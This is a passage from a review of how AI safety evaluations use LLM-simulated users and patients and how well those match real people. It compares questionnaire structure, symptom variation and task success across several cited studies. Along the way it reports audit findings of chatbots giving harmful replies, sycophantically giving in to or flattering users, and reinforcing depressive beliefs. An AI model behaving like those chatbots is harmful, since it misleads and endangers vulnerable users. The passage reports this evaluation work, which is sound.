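A likely cause is that the models make simulated answers too consistent with one another. By a standard criterion, a third of the pairs of subscales in the human data were too alike to count as separate constructs, compared with an average of two thirds in the simulated data. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 items and found that the personas' political and social attitudes were much more tightly linked than people's. Simulated users with this fault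 would rarely combine attitudes that don't seem to belong together, such as trusting a chatbot and ignoring its advice.

### When similar loadings mean little

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared factor structures. Tucker's congruence coefficient measures how similar two sets of loadings, a and b, are:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Researchers often treat values of Tucker's congruence coefficient (φ) above 0.95 as evidence that two factors are practically the same, and values from 0.85 to 0.95 as evidence of fair similarity. But φ is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size. For example, if three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among people and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 among simulated respondents, the order is reversed, yet φ is 1.45/1.49, or 0.97.

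To find out how high the coefficient would be by chance, they shuffled the item labels 500 times and recalculated it each time. On the engagement questionnaire, the models averaged 0.86, but the shuffled loadings averaged 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. On the performance questionnaire, the models averaged 0.83 and the shuffled loadings only 0.37, and all 30 models for which the analysis worked did better than chance. The performance questionnaire therefore gives better evidence that models reproduce the human structure, even though its coefficient is slightly lower.

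The researchers tried to test measurement invariance but dropped the check because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales. The human sample is also small and comes from one country during its first COVID-19 lockdown, so the exact figures may not carry over to other groups.

### Interviews and individual differences

Facts about a person's job are weak predictors of their attitudes. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the copula the same profile information as the models, its score did not improve under cross-validation. Richer personas might do better. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) wrote 32 interview questions meant to bring out personality, such as what makes the person a good friend. They collected answers from 357 people, who took 34 minutes on average. Seven models then read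 each transcript and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person.

The simulated personality scores correlated with the person's own at 0.43 to 0.52 on average, depending on the model. This is higher than the correlation of 0.36 for three doctoral students who rated speakers' personalities from transcripts during the development of the interview, although the students used a shorter questionnaire. With GPT-4o, the interviews also worked about as well as the two-hour life interviews of Park and colleagues.

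Wang and colleagues then compared the distribution of simulated scores with that of a separate sample of 1,559 people. Personas based on the interviews were much better than two simpler kinds of persona at reproducing which traits and items vary most among people. Congruence coefficients were again high but uninformative. For three aspects of extraversion, GPT-4o reached 0.98 to 1.00 with the interviews and 0.97 to 1.00 with personas made of short sentences like "I like to garden", even though respondents simulated from those sentences clustered near the center of the human distribution and varied far too little. The researchers fitted the factor models separately to people and simulated respondents and compared the loadings, but they did not formally test any of the invariance steps.

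They also asked how often people did things like helping new colleagues or insulting someone at work. Except for openness, personality mostly related to these reported behaviors in the same direction in the simulated data as in the human data, but the relationships were often too strong. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* reports weaker results on structure. The models' answers varied less than people's and did not reproduce the questionnaire's structure well, though they followed the trends of individual items. Interview content improved the match with people's answers more than demographic information did.

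Another option is to give the model the person's scores on a different questionnaire. Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, had 177 people complete measures of 91 psychological constructs. GPT-4o then answered as each person, once using only demographic facts and once using their Big Five personality scores as well. Adding the personality scores made the simulated respondents vary much more, closer to the human spread, but only modestly improved how well the simulated scores tracked those of the individual people.

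A simulated population like Stojanov's could therefore have the right number of anxious people, but with the wrong backgrounds and habits. This matters if an evaluator wants to know who is at risk from a chatbot.

### Bias between groups

Simulated respondents could also exaggerate differences between social groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this by changing one fact in a profile and having the model answer again. Switching a profile between manager and non-manager moved the subscale scores by an average of 0.49 standard deviations of the human scores, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and other staff. For education the figures were 0.33 and 0.44, though the human figure rests on only 15 employees with secondary education. Changing the gender moved the scores by 0.06, and the real employees showed no significant gender difference. On average, the models did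 not exaggerate group differences.

Similar average differences do not show that each item works the same way for women and men. Cipriani and colleagues tested for this invariance between simulated women and men, and both new questionnaires passed all four steps. The simulated groups can therefore be compared with each other, but the result does not show that the questionnaires would pass with real women and men.

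*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* compares simulated responses with human data on the CES-D, a widely used depression questionnaire. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered it as personas with different demographic backgrounds. The analysis used the generalized partial credit model, an item response model for items with several ordered answers, to find items that function differently for women and men at the same level of depression. It found such items in the simulated data, but the pattern differed from that in the human data. Further analysis suggested that the differences came more from sampling variation than from the wording of the items.

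Simulated answers would therefore be a poor way to find out which items are unfair to real women or men. Evaluators who require simulated women and men to reach the same total on a depression questionnaire may also select different symptoms in each group, and those differences may not match those among real patients.

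## How safety evaluations check their simulated users, and what item-level answers reveal

Three recent evaluations show how researchers check simulated users. Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika, an app that acts as a friend or romantic partner. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems as therapists for people with alcohol use disorder. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which tests how general-purpose chatbots treat users with vulnerabilities such as depression, mania or psychosis.

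| | Juneja and Lomidze | Steenstra and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | Replika | Four AI therapists, a deliberately harmful one and a self-help booklet | Nine chatbots |
| Simulated users | 9 personas | 15 personas | 30 profiles |
| Model that played them | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Amount of conversation | 1,674 exchanges | 369 sessions | 810 conversations of up to 10 turns |
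| Questionnaire check | Scores in the clinical range for the persona's condition | Agreement with 26 assigned characteristics | None |
| Human check | A psychologist chose the persona descriptions | Nine people rated transcripts | 27 doctors rated single exchanges |

All three found failures that deserve attention. Juneja and Lomidze, for instance, counted 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. Whether such a percentage applies to real users depends on how well the simulated users represent them.

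### Checks against the prompt

An evaluator learns little about a simulated user from a questionnaire if the prompt already contains the answers, as the prompts largely did in both evaluations that used questionnaires.

Juneja and Lomidze based each persona card on a condition, such as major depressive disorder. Gemini then played each persona and filled in a questionnaire for the same condition. Every persona scored in the severe or clinical range. Juneja and Lomidze call this a "sanity check", a fair term because a model would have to ignore its card to fail. The answers also only had to broadly fit the typical symptoms of each condition.

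During the conversations, a second model scored each message from 0 to 1 for its fit with the card, the scenario and the recent dialogue. It sent back any message that scored below 0.8, for up to two rewrites. This check keeps a persona from drifting, but it still compares messages mostly with the card. Only the psychologist's judgment in choosing the cards links the personas to people who have the condition.

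Steenstra and colleagues ran a much more elaborate check. Each persona combined one of five types of alcohol dependence, taken from a study of 1,484 US adults, with one of three stages of readiness to change. It had starting values from 1 to 5 for ten psychological constructs, such as hopelessness and craving, which the model updated after every message from the therapist. For the check, the researchers gave the model the full persona and starting values and had it fill in established questionnaires on the same characteristics.

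The assigned values and the questionnaire scores had rank correlations of 0.97 for hopelessness, 0.91 for self-efficacy and 0.61 for negative core beliefs, the lowest of the ten. Agreement was perfect on the persona's name, age and smoking status. Steenstra and colleagues describe the results as "strong convergent validity". Convergent validity normally means that two separate measures of the same people agree. Here one measure is an instruction and the other is the model's response to it, so this is a manipulation check, and agreement shows that the model followed the instruction. The comparison includes no patients' answers, so it would have given the same result even if real people with alcohol use disorder behaved quite differently.

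Even as a manipulation check, it revealed a problem. For depression, the model put the personas in roughly the right order (rank correlation 0.87) but put many of them in the wrong severity category (agreement 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Totals that were all too high or all too low would produce this pattern.

The nine raters, six professionals and three graduate students, all had experience or knowledge of treating substance use disorders. They gave the simulated patients an average of 3.77 out of 5 for realism. They gave 3.47, not far above the neutral 3, to the statement that a simulated patient could pass for a real one. The raters also read the persona description and the model's internal reasoning, so they were partly judging whether the transcript fitted the description. One praised the simulation because the assigned numbers "match the profile".

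Their criticisms are more informative than the average. They most often noticed that personas in the "action" stage, who should be ready to change, sounded hopeless in the session, even though the questionnaire check had found perfect agreement on the stage of change. Like the overly compliant patients in the Cady evaluation, these simulated patients gave the right answers on a form but behaved differently in conversation.

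Steenstra and colleagues also simulated the outcomes. After each session, a model wrote a journal of the patient's week and chose which harmful events, such as a relapse or a suicide attempt, had happened. The framework can distinguish extremes, since every patient of the deliberately harmful therapist dropped out after one session. But the number of relapses after an ordinary session depends on the model's predictions of how therapy affects drinkers, and agreement between a persona and its questionnaire answers is not evidence that those predictions are accurate.

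### Realistic messages and representative users

Each SIM-VAIL prompt includes the user's vulnerability, what the user wants from the chatbot, and the purpose of the audit. In one, the model plays a user with depressive thinking who pushes the chatbot to agree that nothing will improve, to test whether the chatbot reinforces such beliefs. The 30 profiles pair each of five vulnerabilities with each of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky.

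Weilnhammer and colleagues showed 27 doctors in the UK and the US single user messages with the chatbot's replies, instead of using a questionnaire. The doctors rated the realism of the user messages at 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. Because the doctors had not seen the simulated user's profile, their ratings are better evidence of realism than ratings by people who had. However, realistic messages may still be atypical, and the doctors did not judge whether a message fitted the condition, whether a person would keep pushing for ten turns, or how many users write such things. Of the ten doctors who named a specialty, none was a psychiatrist.

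The doctors also rated how unsafe each reply was. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of the automated safety judge, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same reply. This supports the study's scoring of the chatbots, and "clinically validated" in the title describes that scoring better than it describes the simulated users.

Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their simulated users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients" and that they designed the profiles as a stress test. SIM-VAIL works well for that purpose, because one believable conversation is enough to show that a chatbot can fail. It cannot show how often a chatbot fails real users, because its simulated users are designed to make the chatbot fail.

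In one experiment, they took conversations in which a chatbot had given a clearly concerning reply and rewrote the user message just before it to put less pressure on the chatbot, while keeping the same user, situation and tone. The chatbot's new replies were much less concerning. The measured risk therefore depends heavily on how hard the simulated users push, which can't be determined from a questionnaire score or from the realism of single messages.

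### When a manipulation check is enough

Some evaluations need a manipulation check because they compare simulated users who differ in a controlled way. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, tested a chatbot that interviews patients and recommends antidepressants. They built medical histories from US health records and had simulated patients describe them at different levels of health literacy. One patient might name a drug and dose, while another mentions a morning pill for nerves. The chatbot's first choice of medical concept was right 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% of the time for those with limited literacy.

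Shawon and colleagues found that the simulated patients expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurately, so the gap for low-literacy patients is more likely to come from their wording than from mistakes in their histories. This is good evidence that the chatbot is sensitive to plain or vague language. To estimate the size of the gap for real patients, the researchers would also need to know that people with limited health literacy write as the simulated ones do.

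### Agreement between simulators

Researchers can also check a simulator by replacing it with a different one and seeing whether the results change. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) did this with a benchmark of 500 conversations in which a simulated user puts pressure on an assistant. The benchmark measures two kinds of failure. One is sycophancy, such as giving in to the user without good reason or flattering them. The other is a failure of "calibrated validation", in which the assistant ignores or distorts what the user has said about their feelings and circumstances, or overrides their choices.

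The simulated user sends five messages and follows a hidden plan for what to bring up. Pulipaka and colleagues ran three assistants with three simulators, from weakest to strongest, on 100 conversations for each kind of failure. Each table cell shows the share of conversations in which the assistant failed.

| Assistant and kind of failure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma-4-26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
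|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3, sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, validation | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, validation | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3, validation | 10% | 12% | 31% |

The sycophancy rates barely differed across the three simulators, so they do not depend on the quirks of any one of them. This does not show that the rates are accurate for real people. All three simulators followed the same plans, and models trained as assistants may share faults such as excessive compliance. If all three give up sooner than a person would, they will produce similar but inaccurate rates.

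Validation failures rose by 21 to 25 percentage points between the weakest and the strongest simulator. Repeating the test with the same simulator changed these rates by only 4 to 11 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Pulipaka and colleagues examined 28 scenarios in which the same assistant passed with the weakest simulator and failed with GPT-6 Astra. Astra raised the emotional stakes, repeated vulnerable feelings across messages, and pushed the assistant towards blunt verdicts on other people. The weakest simulator asked cleaner, more analytical questions.

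They conclude that their standard simulator, the weakest of the three, probably underestimates these failures. That follows only if real users behave more like Astra. If most people ask plain questions and mention their feelings once, the lower rates are closer to the truth. Only a test with real people doing the same task could settle this. The ranking of the assistants is more reliable, since GLM failed least and Gemini most on validation with every simulator. The results are therefore more useful for choosing between these assistants than for estimating how often one of them fails.

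Weilnhammer and colleagues made a narrower swap, replacing both the simulated user and the safety judge with GPT-5 for one chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score for concerning behavior rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 10, still below the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the original audit. Because both models changed at once, the rise could come from tougher users or a stricter judge.

### Comparing respondents with the same total

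*The Average Patient* compares simulated patients with real people, item by item. It covers 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and eight human samples that answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and other symptoms. The largest sample for the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, has 41,714 US adults from a national health survey.

The models received a one-line persona, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression", and filled in each questionnaire 50 times per condition, with the items in random order. Half of the prompts for simulated patients added a warning that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. The researchers then made a matched-total comparison:

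1. Take the total score of each simulated response.
2. Find the real respondents who have the same total.
3. Weight the real respondents so that each total is as common among them as among the simulated ones.
4. Compare the two groups' answers to each item.

Matching removes differences in overall severity, so any remaining difference lies in which answers make up the respondents' totals. To measure variation, the researchers took pairs of respondents with the same total and added up the differences between their answers to each question. Suppose two people score 12 on the PHQ-9. One answers 3, the maximum, to the first four questions and 0 to the rest, while the other answers 3 to the last four and 0 to the rest. Their answers differ by 24 points. If two simulated patients reach 12 by answering 1 or 2 to every question, their answers differ by at most 6 points.

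Real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times more than simulated patients with the same totals. The ranges in the table run from the best to the worst model.

| Questionnaire and human sample | How many times more real respondents vary | Real respondents reporting every symptom | Simulated patients reporting every symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9), US adults | 3.5–11.2 | 25% | 40–86% |
| Depression (PHQ-9), older patients in rural China | 3.2–8.2 | 22% | 31–89% |
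| Anxiety (GAD-7), US adults | 3.9–10.7 | 45% | 71–100% |
| General distress (K6), US adults | 2.5–10.0 | 63% | 83–100% |
| Post-traumatic stress (ITQ), UK adults | 1.5–4.3 | 74% | 81–100% |
| Eating disorders (EDE-Q), Mexican adults | 2.7–5.5 | 18% | 71–100% |
| Obsessions and compulsions (OCI-R), UK adults | 2.0–4.2 | 51% | 5–98% |
| Bodily symptoms (PHQ-15), UK adults | 2.1–5.4 | 41% | 2–58% |

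Item-level answers at PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24 explain the difference. Models answered "not at all" to 0 to 4.5% of the questions, against 10 to 15% for real respondents with the same totals. At least 99% of the models' responses reported all of the first eight symptoms, so nearly all of their "not at all" answers must have been to the ninth question, about thoughts of death or self-harm. The simulated patients reported moderate levels of nearly every symptom, whereas real people with high totals usually have some severe symptoms and lack others.

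The simulated patients also combined symptoms differently from real people. The researchers subtracted the average answers for each total score and looked at which symptoms still tended to occur together. Among people with the same total, those who slept badly were slightly more likely to be tired, and those with poor concentration were less likely to have a low mood. Both tendencies were weaker in the simulated patients. The combinations became even less realistic when the researchers added enough random noise for the simulated patients to vary as much as people. Balog and Bakken got a similar result when they flipped pupils' correct answers at random.

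Tests of differential item functioning can miss this lack of variation because they compare average answers at each total score. A simulated group could have the right average for every item even if all its members gave nearly the same answers. *The Average Patient* cites a study by Shen and Han in which four open-weight models failed a test of scalar invariance, and most PHQ-9 items functioned differently for models and people.

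### The information budget

Two ideas in *The Average Patient* explain why the answers are so alike. The first is an information budget. Entropy measures variety in bits, and a choice among n equally likely possibilities has an entropy of log₂ n. For a persona Π and a set of answers X₁ to X_K, the budget is

H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ H(X_k | Π)

H(X) is the entropy of whole response patterns, I(Π; X) is the information the answers carry about the persona, and H(X_k | Π) is the randomness left in the answer to item k once the persona is fixed. Simulated patients can differ only because their personas lead to different answers or because individual answers vary by chance.

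A persona that names one of four severities adds at most 2 bits of information to the answers, and chance also adds little. When the same model filled in the PHQ-9 repeatedly at one severity, the entropy of each answer averaged between 0.29 and 0.73 bits, depending on the model. For real respondents with the same total scores, it averaged 1.15 to 1.51 bits. The maximum for a question with four options is 2 bits. Over nine questions, 0.29 bits each gives 2.6 bits, equivalent to about 6 equally common response patterns. The equivalent is 97 patterns for the most varied model and about 1,300 to 12,500 for people.

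A longer persona allows more varied answers, but the extra information may not affect them. The researchers gave the models 400 different intake forms from CACTUS, a published set of simulated counselling clients. Those forms carry up to 8.6 bits of information, enough for every client to answer differently, but only 43 to 68% of the response patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% in real samples with the same totals.

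### The average-patient hypothesis

The second idea, the average-patient hypothesis, is that a model gives each item the answer typical of the condition and severity in its prompt, with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.05, the chance that any answer on a nine-item questionnaire differs from the typical one is at most 9 × 0.05, or 45%, so at least 55% of responses at the same severity will be identical.

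On the PHQ-9, the answers 1, 2 and 3 correspond naturally to mild, moderate and severe depression. A model that gives one of these answers to all nine questions would score 9, 18 or 27.

| Severity in the prompt | Official PHQ-9 range | Predicted total | Median total of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | No single level | 21 |
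| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

The prediction is close for moderate and severe depression but too low for mild depression. For ten models, the researchers also asked each question on its own and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The most likely answer matched the stated severity on 63 to 85% of the items.

The hypothesis also explains the exceptions. On the questionnaire about bodily symptoms, fainting appeared in only 21% of the simulated responses, compared with 76% of responses from real people with the same total scores. Fainting is not typical of the condition in the prompt, so the models tended to leave it out. A simulated group can therefore report almost every symptom of depression but lack unusual symptoms that many real patients have.

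The usual PHQ-9 cut-off for diagnosing depression is 10, so a model that takes "mild depression" to mean a diagnosis has some reason to score above the mild range. But the two models that the researchers told only about a mild effect on daily life, without mentioning depression, still scored above the mild range in 94% and 98% of responses. The PHQ-9 filter in the Cady evaluation would have accepted a typical total of 17 as "moderate", although 17 is above the official moderate range.

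### People who pretend to be ill

Anyone playing a patient, human or simulated, might exaggerate in this way. Psychologists who study faked illness can test this, because they ask healthy people to feign a disorder and compare their answers with those of patients. *The Average Patient* uses a public dataset of this kind, with 69 students who had suffered a psychological or physical injury, 46 uninjured students who answered honestly, and 39 uninjured students whom the experimenters told to fake an injury for a reduction in tuition fees. All rated 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

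The students who faked an injury answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.03). The ratio was 0.99 for honest uninjured students and at most 0.37 for models playing an injured student. Acting a part therefore does not explain why the models answered "not at all" so much less often, since the students who faked an injury were also acting.

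Existing tests for faking would not have caught the models. One index for this questionnaire counts extreme answers to rarely reported symptoms, and it flagged no simulated patient from 14 of the 17 models. The simulated patients claimed too many moderate symptoms rather than extreme ones.

### Consequences for the system under test

To test whether this affects evaluations, the researchers had simulated patients answer a fixed interview with one question for each PHQ-9 symptom. A model then rated the symptoms from the transcript. The interviewer and rater together form a simple version of the kind of assessment agent a clinic might want to test. Some patients received only a stated severity, and others received a survey participant's actual PHQ-9 answers as private background.

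The agent placed 20 to 26% of the simulated patients with a stated severity in the matching PHQ-9 range, depending on the model that played them, and 42 to 61% of those with a real symptom profile. Nearly all the matches in the first group were severe patients, who made up a quarter of it. The agent rated 99 to 100% of the others above their stated severity. A developer who trusted the stated severities would conclude that the agent exaggerates and might adjust it to give lower ratings, which would make it more likely to underrate real patients.

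The patients with a stated severity also could not be used to test whether the agent recognizes that a symptom is absent. The agent rated at most 0.3% of the first eight symptoms as absent in these patients, so an agent that reported every symptom for every patient would have done just as well. In the patients with real profiles, 18.8% of these symptoms were absent. Reporting every symptom would have been right 81% of the time for these patients, while the actual agent was right 96 to 98% of the time.

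Five graduate students with no clinical training rated 64 of the transcripts without seeing the profiles. They placed 56% of the patients with a real profile in the right range, compared with 35% of those with a stated severity. Errors by the automated rater therefore don't fully explain the gap.

Suicidal thoughts are the most worrying case for a safety evaluation. On the PHQ-9, 84 to 100% of simulated patients with a one-line persona reported thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 42% of real respondents with similarly high totals. Among the CACTUS clients, 0 to 20% did. An evaluator could test a chatbot almost entirely on suicidal users or on hardly any, depending on where the personas came from, even though both groups' totals fell in the same range.

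The error also carries over to tools trained on simulated patients. The researchers trained a simple model to predict, from the other eight answers, whether a person reports such thoughts. For people with total scores of 15 or more, the version trained on simulated patients predicted a 73 to 99% chance of reporting them, whereas 38.5 to 57.5% of real respondents in that range did.

### How far richer prompts and real profiles help

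The researchers tried several simpler remedies with seven of the models. The table shows the typical variation on the PHQ-9, as a percentage of the variation among real respondents with the same totals, and the share of "not at all" answers to the first eight questions at totals from 15 to 24.

| What the model received | Variation | "Not at all" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents, for comparison | 100% | 9.9% |
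| One-line persona | 16% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a reminder that people differ | 29% | 0.1% |
| The same, with a short biography | 23% | 0.0% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% | 0.2% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48% | 0.5% |
| TalkDep personas | 41% | 0.0% |
| CACTUS clients | 39% | 1.1% |

The TalkDep personas are 300- to 580-word descriptions that their developers wrote with three clinical psychologists. They more than doubled the variation, but a classifier could still tell their answers from real people's at least as easily as before. Larger models and more reasoning did not solve the problem either. None of the 52 combinations of models and settings exceeded 57% of human variation.

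Real symptom profiles worked better because the model only had to put the symptoms into words, not invent them. Using these profiles restored half to two thirds of their original variation in the interviews. Symptom ratings based on the transcripts correlated at 0.70 to 0.83 with those in the profiles. Much of the remaining error came from exaggeration. When a profile said that a symptom had occurred on "several days", the human raters rated it higher in 75% of cases.

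A developer without access to patient records can draw profiles from an item response model fitted to survey data. These profiles varied as much as real people's and were hard to distinguish from them. However, the model assumes that symptoms are unrelated among people with the same level of depression, so the profiles lacked the real tendency of bodily symptoms to occur together. Such profiles could pass tests of total scores, variation and separability and still contain unrealistic combinations of symptoms.

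A real profile determines which symptoms a simulated patient has, but not whether the patient resists advice, hides something or follows a harmful suggestion. The fixed interview gave patients little opportunity to do any of these. In the harm formula, real profiles improve the estimate of P(x), the share of users with each pattern of answers, but they don't test P(harm | x), the probability of harm given that pattern.

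The study has other limits. The comparison with people who feign rests on one dataset with 39 such people. The human samples also differ from the personas in country, language and how they took the questionnaire. These differences matter, because a classifier distinguished the Chinese patients from US respondents with the same totals about as well as it distinguished most models from those US respondents. The evidence on variation is firmer, because every model varied less than the real respondents in every sample where the researchers could measure variation. The 17 models are no longer the strongest available, and the researchers used the TalkDep and CACTUS personas without their developers' dialogue systems, which might produce more varied patients.

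## Experiments that give people and simulated users the same task

Questionnaire checks leave open whether simulated users and people fare equally well with the system under test. Researchers can measure this directly by giving both groups the same tasks with the same system. If only the user changes, any difference in the results beyond chance must come from the user:

simulation error = average outcome with simulated users − average outcome with people

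The argument from matching scores depends on the assumption that this error is zero. Replacing one simulator with another, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, cannot measure the error.

A good experiment also reports how much two groups of people differ from each other, as Balog and Bakken did with pupils. Most experiments so far measure only task success, such as whether an assistant exchanges the right keyboard, and are not directly relevant to safety.

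### Equal averages that hide different results

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. A model normally plays the customer, following a written brief. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in exactly the required state and includes the required information in its replies.

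The researchers first ran each of the shop's tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

To compare people with the simulated customer, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

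calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |human success at level i − simulated success at level i|

The levels are the six groups of tasks, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i. The result is the typical gap in percentage points, regardless of direction.

| Participants | Success, all ages | Calibration error, all ages | Success, ages 18–34 | Calibration error, ages 18–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
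| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | | | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | | | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | | | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The simulated customer's average success rate is exactly 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and speakers of Standard American English averaged 50.6%. At individual difficulty levels, however, the two rates differ by an average of 11.7 points. People did better than the simulated customer at some levels and worse at others, and these differences cancelled out in the overall rates, as errors on single questions can in a test total. Comparing only the overall rates would therefore make the simulator look almost perfect.

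Speakers of African American Vernacular English averaged 10.6 points lower than their simulated counterparts. This gap accounts for roughly half of the group's calibration error of 20.3.

### How much of the gap comes from choosing the tasks

A task that failed in all five simulated runs may still have, for example, a 15% chance of success on each run. If researchers choose tasks because of their extreme results, later results on those tasks will tend to be less extreme, even if nothing else changes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

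To estimate how large the effect could be, suppose that every true success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely before the five runs. A task that succeeded k times out of five then has an expected true success rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Successes in five runs | Observed rate | Expected rate in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
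| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The two columns of rates differ by 8.6 points on average, so comparing GPT-4o's first five runs with new runs of the same GPT-4o customer would produce a calibration error of about that size. If most tasks nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, the error would be smaller, around 5 points. Chance differences among the participants also add to the error, because the formula counts gaps in both directions. Much of the 11.7 could therefore be an effect of the design.

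Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. Regression to the mean would produce the first error, although the gap is larger than expected. On tasks where simulated users never succeeded, US participants succeeded in 30.8% of conversations, about twice the 14% in the table. The second error is harder to explain this way. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, US participants succeeded in 39.0% of conversations, well below the expected 57%. But there are only three tasks at each simulated success rate, so one or two unusual tasks could produce such a gap.

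The same problem affects an experiment on politeness. The researchers told the simulated customer to use phrases like "please" and "thank you" sparingly and reran the 18 tasks, and 11 of them moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that the difficulty levels are sensitive to the prompt. But under the assumption behind the table, repeating the five runs with the old prompt would also move about 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level.

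Seshadri and colleagues found a gap of 11.2 points in success between American speakers of Standard American English and American speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulator with a single success rate cannot be right for both groups. Regression to the mean cannot explain the gap, since both groups worked on the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated results. The gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, though one of the two groups had only 22 members in that age range. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so dialect may not be the only cause. The differences between countries were not significant.

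Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each type. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent and 40.0% to the user, compared with 24.5% and 62.2% of the human failures. Someone who improved the agent using only simulated conversations would work mainly on its execution errors and might overlook how it handles misunderstandings. However, some of the human failures may have occurred because participants misread their brief, which real customers don't have.

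### Success rates that depend on the simulator

Seshadri and colleagues also ran all 115 shop tasks with four models as the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success rates across repeated runs with the same customer had a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points, so chance probably explains only part of the difference.

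In other benchmarks, the choice of simulator affects results to varying degrees. In *GAUGE* (2026), the same agents on the same tasks earned an average reward of 0.32 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user and 0.21 with GPT-5.4. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across simulators for an agent running on GPT-5.5.

### Customers who make the agent's job easier

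*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study on the same benchmark. The researchers had 451 people in the US play customers in 165 shop and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, so the researchers could compare people with other people, which *Lost in Simulation* does not do, as well as with 31 simulators.

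They summarize the comparison in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behavior: communication style, how users give information, how they ask for and express clarity, and how they react to problems. The fifth compares the users' ratings of the agent, and the sixth is 100 × (1 − calibration error). Each behavior score averages several measures of the form

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

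where M is the simulator's average and H is the human average. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (best simulator) | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
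| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

The calibration error between groups of people is 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points, so we shouldn't expect a simulator to reach zero. GPT-4o's error is 0.096, which makes it about as close to people as another group of people would be, although its style is far from human. GPT-5.1 has a higher index than GPT-4o but predicts the agent's success much less accurately. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent will succeed should therefore use the calibration error rather than the index.

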